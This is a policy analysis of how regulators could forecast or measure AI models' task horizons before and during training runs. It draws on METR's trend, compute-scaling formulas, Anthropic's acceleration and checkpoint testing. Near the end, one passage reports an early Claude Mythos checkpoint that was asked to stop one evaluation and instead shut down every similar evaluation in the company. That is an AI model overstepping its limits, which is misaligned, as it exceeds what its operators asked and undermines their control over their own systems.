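Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks with reliable human timings. In 2025, METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. *how to game the metr plot* gives the first interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger suite of January 2026 narrowed this to about 3 to 12 hours. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

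Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, see a problem with the trend line, though they do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model that improves slightly can cross that whole range, increasing its horizon by a factor of 15.

The frontier went through much of this stretch in 2024. METR measured GPT-4o's horizon at about six minutes, and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released that December. Some of the fast growth in a trend line that starts in 2024 may therefore reflect longer tasks that were hardly any harder. This can't explain all of it, because the horizon grew just as fast from one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later, entirely above the flat stretch.

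Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in principle for the pattern to stay regular beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. If there is another flat stretch between 40 and 160 hours, a model could pass a one-month limit after a small improvement, and a forecast from the earlier trend would not predict this. A steep stretch would instead make horizons seem to stall.

They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The trend in METR's chart therefore seems to reflect real growth in ability, even where the hours on its axis are doubtful.

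The trend in the 80% horizon is harder to extend than the trend in the 50% horizon. METR fits each model's success curve with only two parameters, so an improvement on very long tasks flattens the whole curve and can lower the estimated 80% horizon. This may be why Opus 4.6 had double GPT-5.2's 50% horizon but barely improved on its 80% horizon. A limit on the 80% horizon would still reflect more reliable work.

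### The gap between forecast horizons and real research

Naam objects that even a correct forecast of METR's number would be misleading. He used data OpenAI and Google published on how often their AI agents complete real tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, he found horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

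The METR 80% horizons predicted from the ECI were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR times people who are new to a task, which could explain a gap of up to ten times, but not all of either of these gaps.

He also argues that the gap is widening, and OpenAI's November data offer a rough check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Two success rates are just enough to fix METR's logistic curve for each month, taking each group of tasks at its middle length:

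| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's measure. The 80% horizon hardly changed, as Naam says. These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures are well below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the October figure is about the same as Naam's.

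The usual reply is that METR measures something else, because its tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. Witkin, citing METR's own list in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require using a limited resource sparingly and rarely penalize mistakes.

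Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is easiest to use on tasks where a program can check the answer, so progress may be faster on those tasks than on others. That difference would fit both METR's fast trend and Naam's slow one.

OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. If they assigned harder tasks, the success rates in OpenAI's data understate the progress. The rates also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run models, according to the same Russian report.

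For an agreement, the dispute is mainly about what the limit should be. Governments that choose METR's scale because it is the only one with a long record can still forecast when models will reach the limit. Switching to real tasks would leave forecasters with less than a year of data, which comes from the companies the agreement would restrict.

### What a regulator could state before a run

Suppose a developer plans to start a three-month training run in two months, and the best released model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The new model would finish training in five months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the central forecast for its horizon is 40 × 2^(5/3.6), or about 105 hours.

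Three sources of error determine the width of the forecast's range. METR puts the usual error in a measured horizon at a factor of two. The choice between doubling times of 89 and 196 days changes a five-month forecast by a factor of about 1.4 either way. Individual models can also land above or below the trend, and the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests a factor of about 1.5.

Multiplying all three factors would assume that the errors all go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can add the squares of their logarithms, take the square root and convert back from a logarithm, which gives a combined factor of 2.4. The forecast is then about 105 hours, probably between 44 and 250.

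This range seems too narrow, judging by the published forecasts. A factor of 2.4 would have covered four of the seven forecasts in the table above, but not *Think Fast*, *AI 2027* or METR's seven-month trend. A factor of four would have covered all but *Think Fast*, and would widen the range to 26–420 hours.

A limit of 160 hours lies inside both ranges, so the forecast can give only a probability that the model would exceed it. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale and the factor of 2.4 is one standard deviation, that probability is about 32%. With a factor of four, it is 38%.

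The agreement would then have to set a maximum acceptable chance of passing 160 hours. If governments set it at one in twenty, the regulator could allow this run only if the best existing horizon were below about 15 hours, even with the narrower range. Steady growth alone would require a far smaller warning margin, and the best models have already passed 15 hours.

The range would be the same for any run that ends on that date, however many chips the developer uses. A forecast from earlier models alone doesn't use the size of the run, which a regulator can know in advance.

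## Can a horizon be forecast from the compute a run will use?

A regulator could use the planned compute of a training run to forecast its task horizon fairly well relative to other runs that use the same algorithms. Four times the compute should give a horizon about 1.9 times as long. Forecasts from compute work badly over time because algorithms and training methods keep changing. In 2025 and 2026, horizons grew much faster than the growth in compute alone can explain.

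*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most complete attempt to link compute to horizons. It estimates how much later long horizons would arrive if developers expanded their compute more slowly, but a regulator can apply the same equations to a single run.

### How horizons could depend on compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. A developer who learns to get the same result with half the operations has doubled its effective compute without buying a chip. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and nothing else:

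Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier for better algorithms, and F is a smooth function of unspecified shape. Using ten times as much compute would therefore lengthen the horizon as much as making the algorithms ten times better.

They also need a rule for how fast A grows, and they take one from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the operations a developer spends on trying out ideas rather than on training the final model. The number λ sets how much extra experimenting speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. (This β has nothing to do with the steepness of METR's success curve.)

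Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when A^β grows faster than E^λ and speeds up when it grows more slowly. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, half of any gap between A's current growth rate and this long-run rate closes within months.

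Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

If a developer always spends the same shares of its research compute on training and on experiments, both grow as fast as the total, and the equation becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons grew at a steady rate, and so did research compute. If both rates are constant, γ must be constant too, however large effective compute becomes. Only a power law has this property, so F must be one. In logarithms it is a straight line:

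log Y = α + γ × (log A + log C)

where α is a constant that sets the height of the line. If this is right, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of horizons.

The result assumes that compute is what limits AI research. Labour does not appear in the rule for A, so adding researchers, human or AI, would achieve nothing without more chips for experiments. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the theory to hold only until such a feedback loop begins.

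An appendix adds human researchers to the rule, using estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Including human staff therefore changes the forecast only slightly, but AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than staff.

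### Testing the straight line

If a developer trains models of several sizes with the same algorithms, A is fixed, and the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of openly available models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

Most of these models' horizons were imputed by converting scores on other benchmarks into task lengths, rather than measured with METR's procedure. The Llama models were run on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally runs them, and the paper advises giving those results less weight.

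The 30 resulting data points were fitted with lines that share one slope but differ in height for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for the different heights (shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The points levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size to make the best use of its compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published formula to predict each model's training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from its size and the amount of data, then calculated the least compute that could have reached the same loss. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949.

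The line holds reasonably well over a factor of about 10,000 in training compute, but it is based on only two model families, and the paper does not call the evidence decisive. Some levelling off also remained after the adjustment. A curve that lets γ fall as compute grows fitted slightly better, at 0.972, though adding an adjustable parameter nearly always improves the fit.

The test also provides no evidence about the rule for A, because the algorithms within each family stay the same. It supports the claim that larger runs have longer horizons at a predictable rate, but the long-range forecast also requires that more experimental compute improve algorithms at a predictable rate.

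### The projection to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years through 2030, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth then continued at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these forecasts, compute growth starts to slow in about 2028.

With that slowdown, a one-month 50% horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Delays are longer for more demanding milestones because models reach them later, after more years of slow growth. In a variant where γ falls as compute grows, the delay for a one-week 50% horizon increases from two years to seven.

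Even the earlier date now looks too late. If the best models of autumn 2026 have horizons of about 40 hours, two more doublings at 3.6 months each would bring them to 160 hours in the first half of 2027. The error is in the pace that Whitfill and colleagues projected before the expected slowdown, based on horizons doubling every seven months. The slowdown can't account for the error, because OpenAI's forecasts put it after the first half of 2027.

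### A planned run with four times the compute

For two runs with the same algorithms, the ratio of their horizons is the ratio of their compute raised to the power γ. The paper's appendix gives γ as about 0.454, estimated from the Llama and Qwen models. At that value, four times the compute gives about 1.9 times the horizon, and ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the horizon. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

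Suppose, as before, that the best existing model has a 40-hour horizon and a developer plans a run that ends in five months. The new run will use four times the compute of the existing model. If the algorithms stay the same, the formula predicts a horizon of 75 hours.

But algorithms will probably improve in the meantime. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that these improvements make compute go about 3.5 times as far each year, which is about 1.7 times over five months. Effective compute then rises by 4 × 1.7, or 6.8 times, and the forecast becomes 95 hours. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of run.

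| Compute, relative to the existing model | Forecast with the same algorithms | Forecast with improving algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40 hours | 51 hours |
| 4 times | 75 hours | 95 hours |
| 10 times | 114 hours | 145 hours |

A forecast from earlier models would give about 105 hours for all three runs. The compute formula gives a different forecast for each, which a regulator needs when deciding between a small run and a large one.

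The agreement between 95 and 105 hours is weak evidence for the formula. Whitfill and colleagues obtained the rate of algorithmic progress by dividing the growth rate of horizons by γ and subtracting the growth rate of compute. They credited algorithms with whatever compute didn't explain, so their formula has to reproduce the past trend.

The small value of γ also makes the formula hard to use in reverse. A regulator might do this to find the largest run that would stay under a horizon limit. If the forecast horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the compute estimate will be wrong by a factor of 4.6.

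### Why other slopes are steeper

A simpler estimate, in the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, fits a line on logarithmic axes to the 50% horizons from METR's chart and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the same models. The slope was 0.694, so ten times the compute went with about five times the horizon. With Whitfill's γ, the same increase in compute gives only 2.8 times the horizon.

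The gap arises because the forum's line runs through models that different developers trained in different years, and newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. With γ at 0.454, the horizon then grows about 3.5-fold a year.

A plot of horizon against compute alone would show 3.5 times the horizon for 4.5 times the compute, which would suggest that ten times the compute gives nearly seven times the horizon. Part of that gain comes from better algorithms. The forum's figure is lower than seven, probably because real models aren't released in order of size. The forum post cites Qwen2 72B, which used roughly the same compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon, and says the data could not separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

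The fit was also loose, with an R² of 0.73, and release date predicted horizons better than compute did. A line through OpenAI's GPT models alone fitted better, with the horizon growing 3.2 times for each tenfold increase in compute, but it used only four data points. One commenter suggested that compute looked like a poor predictor partly because METR's list consists of frontier models, and that the link would be clearer if developers trained efficient models of every size.

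A regulator could use the steeper slope to forecast the next model in a series, as long as algorithms and compute keep growing together as they have. The slope would be misleading for comparing two runs due to finish at the same time. It would also predict no improvement from a new run that used the same compute as the last one.

### What the number of operations leaves out

#### Algorithmic progress

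The forecast of 95 hours depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which nobody knows precisely. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated close to 3 times. Other researchers have published figures of about 6 times and of 16 to 60 times.

Part of the spread comes from definitions. Researchers can ask how much less compute a developer needs today to match a model from a year ago. That tends to give a high figure, because the developer can copy known methods and sometimes train on the older model's output. A regulator needs to know how much further a run at the frontier will get, where there is nothing yet to copy. But even if the highest figures overstate frontier progress, the effect on the forecast is large:

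| Algorithmic progress per year | Forecast for the run with 4 times the compute |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 95 hours |
| 6 times | 105 hours |
| 16 times | 127 hours |
| 60 times | 163 hours |

If the formula is right, the recent growth in horizons implies fast algorithmic progress. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months and compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' subtraction implies that algorithms improve about 36-fold a year. Alternatively, γ may have risen since Meta and Alibaba trained the models used to estimate it. The horizon data can't show which explanation is right.

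Whitfill and colleagues assume at one point that the training run accounts for about a tenth of a developer's research compute. In their theory, the experiments in the other nine tenths improve the algorithms, so a regulator who inspects only the planned run would also miss most of the compute that determines A.

#### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes was more than twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon METR had measured when GPT-4.5 came out. A regulator who ranked runs by compute would have given GPT-4.5 more scrutiny than GPT-5.

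OpenAI's data on its base models, meaning the models at the end of pretraining, suggest why. In November 2026 the company published the models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as a larger exception.

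GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both fall within that flat period, and their 50% horizons are about six minutes and 5.9 hours, a nearly 60-fold difference. The flat stretch may partly be a measurement artefact, because OpenAI used a small set of test data and changed how its models split text into pieces during these years. But a moderate improvement in pretraining that the measurements missed would still leave most of the growth in horizons unexplained.

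#### Reinforcement learning

The formula counts every operation in a training run equally, whether it is used for pretraining or reinforcement learning. One commenter on the forum post noted that two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above a line drawn through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reinforcement learning seems to have given them longer horizons for the same compute. Nobody outside the companies knows the best split between the two phases, or how it changes as runs grow.

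Epoch AI found a similar break when it compared ways of describing progress on several measures of ability. On three of them, two separate lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch cautions that developers expanded reinforcement learning, began producing long written reasoning and started using more compute to run models within the same few months, so it is hard to say which change caused the faster progress.

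Counting operations can also understate the size of a reinforcement learning run. The model writes out long attempts at tasks a piece at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Another commenter estimated that chips might do useful arithmetic about 12% of the time while a model writes, compared with about 40% in pretraining. By that estimate, two runs that each used the same data center for three months could differ more than threefold in their number of operations. A regulator would need to know how the developer divided the run between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as the total number of operations.

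#### Compute spent when the model runs

After training, a reasoning model can use more or less compute on a task by writing a longer or shorter chain of thought. A developer can therefore lengthen a model's horizon without another training run by giving it a larger compute budget. Whitfill and colleagues left this compute out of their data, which cover only training and experiments.

METR's published horizons apply to the budget METR sets for each run, and a company can exceed that budget on its own machines. Anyone forecasting a horizon from training compute would have to state how much compute the finished model was expected to use per task, and officials could not easily hold the developer to that figure.

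### Anthropic sped up without a faster build-up of compute

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best check so far on whether faster progress requires faster growth in compute. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and had access to data on training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

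Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that training compute, though still growing, had not grown fast enough to explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in the research, a figure METR called very uncertain.

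A forecaster who applied Whitfill and colleagues' theory to Anthropic's compute plans in October 2025 would have predicted no acceleration in horizon growth. Their equation makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth, and compute growth did not speed up. The forecaster would have expected a year of progress at the old rate and seen about two years' worth.

The size of the shortfall in horizon terms depends on how the index converts to horizons. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed number of index points, and Anthropic's horizons had been doubling every seven months. After one year, the compute-based forecast would have fallen short by the following amounts.

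| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Speed-up | Actual horizon ÷ forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across METR's analysis choices | 1.1 times | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 1.6 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times | 2.9 |
| Highest across METR's analysis choices | 2.9 times | 9.6 |

The compute-based forecast would have been nearly right at the low end, but on the main estimate it would have missed by almost as much as METR's old trend line missed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. If Anthropic's horizons were already doubling faster than every seven months before the break, the shortfall would be larger in every row.

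The conversion is the weakest step, because the index does not measure horizons. It combines scores on tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it could exaggerate real improvement. METR also said that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change in pace look larger than it was. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

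Outsiders can't check the finding about compute either, because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The reason is plausible, but it means that companies have the most reason to withhold the very details a forecaster would need to fix the compute formula.

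#### Why the formula would have failed

Anthropic's acceleration has competing explanations, which imply different changes to the forecasting method. If METR is right that AI assistance caused most of it, the rule for algorithmic progress needs a term for AI labour. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, though he thinks compute could still become the limit somewhat later. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but was not confident.

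In Whitfill and colleagues' version with labour, using their estimates for OpenAI and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, raising horizon growth 1.9 times would take a research workforce that grew about 40-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, a rate only AI systems could reach. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered casually and one person's speedup can differ from the whole company's.

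*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, gives another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so after OpenAI's. Few people attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 were much weaker.

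The timing fits Epoch AI's finding that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's faster pace could fade once the company has collected the gains from reinforcement learning, if nostalgebraist is right, or it could continue or increase, if METR is right. Which of them is right hardly matters for a compute-based forecast made in October 2025, because neither explanation involves a faster build-up of compute.

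Most forecasters considered a change of this kind possible but unlikely. In a pilot survey described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. Anthropic's twofold speed-up is below that threshold, but it came three years before 2029. A regulator who allowed for no acceleration would have made a stronger assumption than these forecasters did.

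### Measuring effective compute instead of estimating it

Much of the difficulty comes from having to guess A. A regulator could avoid some of this guessing by using a measure that reflects both a model's compute and its algorithms. Log-perplexity does this for pretraining, since a larger run and a better algorithm both lower it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure for companies to share.

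Tracking pretraining loss would have revealed a change in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The figures alone don't show how much of this came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms, but a regulator interested in the result wouldn't have to separate them.

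Log-perplexity has a different weakness, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. It would have given almost no warning of the rapid growth in horizons between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Companies also split text into tokens differently and would need a shared set of test data, so Mowshowitz suggests first comparing models within one company's series. Unlike the number of operations, perplexity is unknown before a run begins, because the developer has to measure it on at least a partly trained model.

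## Can a horizon be measured while training is still under way?

Testers can measure a task horizon during training, while there is still time to stop the run, by giving a checkpoint the same tasks they would give the finished model. This works best during reinforcement learning, when the model can already use tools. A checkpoint from pretraining needs extra training before it can attempt the tasks, and its horizon will probably be much shorter than the finished model's.

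### The steps of a checkpoint test

The developer first saves a checkpoint, as it would anyway, and records how much compute the run has used. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the checkpoint file, lets testers check that nobody swaps their copy later. The hash can't confirm that the developer handed over its newest checkpoint, so inspectors would have to check that by comparing the copy with the run's logs.

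If the run is still in pretraining, the copy has to be turned into an agent before its horizon can be measured. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using small models that solve chess puzzles. They gave checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining the same supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, and then ran reinforcement learning on each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. An agreement would need a fixed recipe of this kind, so that differences between checkpoints come from the training run and not from what the testers added.

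The testers then do elicitation and run the main test, as they would for a finished model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for the whole process. Later tests in the same training run should go faster, because the testers can reuse their access and much of their scaffold.

Officials then have to decide whether the run may continue. The result must be below the limit by a warning margin that covers the model's growth until they can act again.

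### Why an early checkpoint understates the finished model

A pretraining checkpoint lacks the rest of its pretraining and all of the developer's reinforcement learning. The growth in horizons from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 suggests that the missing reinforcement learning can matter more than the missing pretraining.

Testers could once have made up for this by repeating the developer's reinforcement learning on a copy of the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. But the paper adds that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Repeating the reinforcement learning for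 a frontier model would now require a large training run.

Extra pretraining also makes reinforcement learning work better. In the chess models, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by a roughly fixed amount. Shen and colleagues found that this amount was larger for checkpoints with more pretraining. If an early checkpoint gains 5 percentage points per tenfold increase and a later one gains 8, a 10-point gap between them grows to 16 points after a hundredfold increase. So the more reinforcement learning a developer plans, the more a test during pretraining will underestimate the final model's score.

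The same study found that pretraining loss predicted fairly well how a model would score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A regulator could therefore use a checkpoint's loss to estimate its score after such training, which would take less compute than training a copy. The models had at most a billion parameters, though, and the evidence outside chess comes from one model trained on maths text.

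A checkpoint from reinforcement learning can usually attempt the tasks as it is, but testers still have to check that their scaffold suits it. In December 2024, critics noticed that OpenAI's published scores for o1 were lower than they expected. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had tested an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, as quoted in thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. A checkpoint like that may have most of the final model's ability and still fail long tasks because it ignores part of the request.

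Training can also make a model worse at some tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on maths problems. Both improved at maths, but their scores on other kinds of task sometimes rose and sometimes fell. An earlier checkpoint can therefore beat the final model at a task the agreement covers, so officials should count the longest horizon among all the checkpoints a developer keeps.

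### Pausing the run or letting it continue

If the developer pauses a 90-day run for one to two weeks to test the model, the run takes 8 to 16% longer. Four such pauses make it 31 to 62% longer. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle chips cost about $34 million a week. The developer could use them for other work, so the real cost should be lower.

If training continues during the test, the model under test falls behind the model in training. The table shows how far, for a 90-day run that uses compute at a steady rate and a test that takes two weeks. The third column uses Whitfill and colleagues' slope, in which four times the compute gives 1.9 times the horizon. The last column is based on the more cautious assumption that the horizon grows as fast as the compute.

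| Test starts | Compute at the end of the test, relative to the start | Horizon growth, Whitfill's slope | Horizon growth, cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Day 45 | 1.3 times | 1.13 times | 1.3 times |
| Day 76 | 1.2 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times |

Whitfill's slope comes from finished models of different sizes, and a large model halfway through training isn't equivalent to a finished model with half the compute, so the growth in the third column is only a guide. But late in a run, two more weeks of training add little on either assumption, much less than METR's measurement error of about a factor of two.

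Letting the run continue therefore seems better for most tests, as long as the developer doesn't put the newer checkpoints to work before the result arrives. A pause makes more sense when the last result was close to the trigger or the developer has just changed how it trains the model.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest public evidence that a model can change a lot between checkpoints comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

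AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April checkpoint had never done. AISI concluded that later versions of a single model can noticeably change estimates of what frontier AI can do.

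If The Last Ones were typical of 20-hour tasks, METR's success curve (with β set to 1) would put the horizon at about 9 hours for the first checkpoint and 30 hours for the second. At 3.6 months per doubling, that much growth normally takes over six months. But ten attempts at one task are far too few to estimate a horizon. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, but the size of that improvement is still uncertain.

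METR's chart lists the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and labels the entry "early", so the figure may describe a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. A regulator who used published horizons would need to know which checkpoint each one was measured on.

### What developers report about their own checkpoints

Developers already test several versions of a model, sometimes called "snapshots", but mostly to assess its safety. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, covers a near-final checkpoint and the launched model, which had small improvements from later training on the same base model. OpenAI repeated most tests on the launched model but reused the checkpoint's results for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and for two persuasion studies with human participants.

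A regulator should be wary of applying an earlier checkpoint's results to a later version. Doing so is reasonable if the extra training was minor, but the developer decides what counts as minor, and the two Mythos checkpoints suggest that a later version can be much better at long tasks.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Some had gone through safety training, and others were "helpful-only" versions without it. The helpful-only versions are useful for measuring a horizon because a model that refuses a task looks the same as one that can't do it.

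According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic bases its decisions on the release candidates and on trends during training. An outside regulator could therefore ask for the same data. Anthropic saw early signs in training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version before letting staff use it widely. That version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

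The 24-hour review was much faster than a horizon test, but it checked whether the model might damage the company's systems and did not measure its horizon. Waiting for METR's test would have delayed internal use by one to two weeks. Anthropic also admitted that it found oversights late in its evaluation that could have made it underestimate the model's abilities. Outside testers with a week and an unfamiliar checkpoint can easily make the same mistake.

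Early checkpoints can be more dangerous to test than finished models. The newsletter writer kenhuangus summarises Anthropic's account of an early Mythos version that was asked to stop one evaluation but shut down every similar evaluation in the company. Anthropic found no clear cases that severe in the final model. Testers would need to isolate checkpoints at least as carefully as finished models.

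### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

A checkpoint test would be far more useful if it also told officials where the run was heading. Khatri and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on maths problems, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average success rate. They then fitted a curve to the early scores:

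R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the reinforcement learning compute used so far and R is the success rate. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the highest rate the model would reach, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. In an invented example where R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model would reach 40% when C equals M and about 47% when C is twice M.

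For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the scores up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

Errors of that size would be tiny compared with those in horizon forecasts. Suppose testers predicted a success rate near 50% on 50-hour tasks and were wrong by two percentage points. The estimated horizon would be off by 8% if β is 1, and by 14% with the flatter curve, where β is 0.6.

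But Khatri and colleagues predicted the success rate on problems very similar to those in training, while a horizon covers long tasks that may resemble nothing in the training data. They left multi-turn agent tasks for future work. Their fits also excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and the close match held only for stable training methods. Some settings they tried made training unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours.

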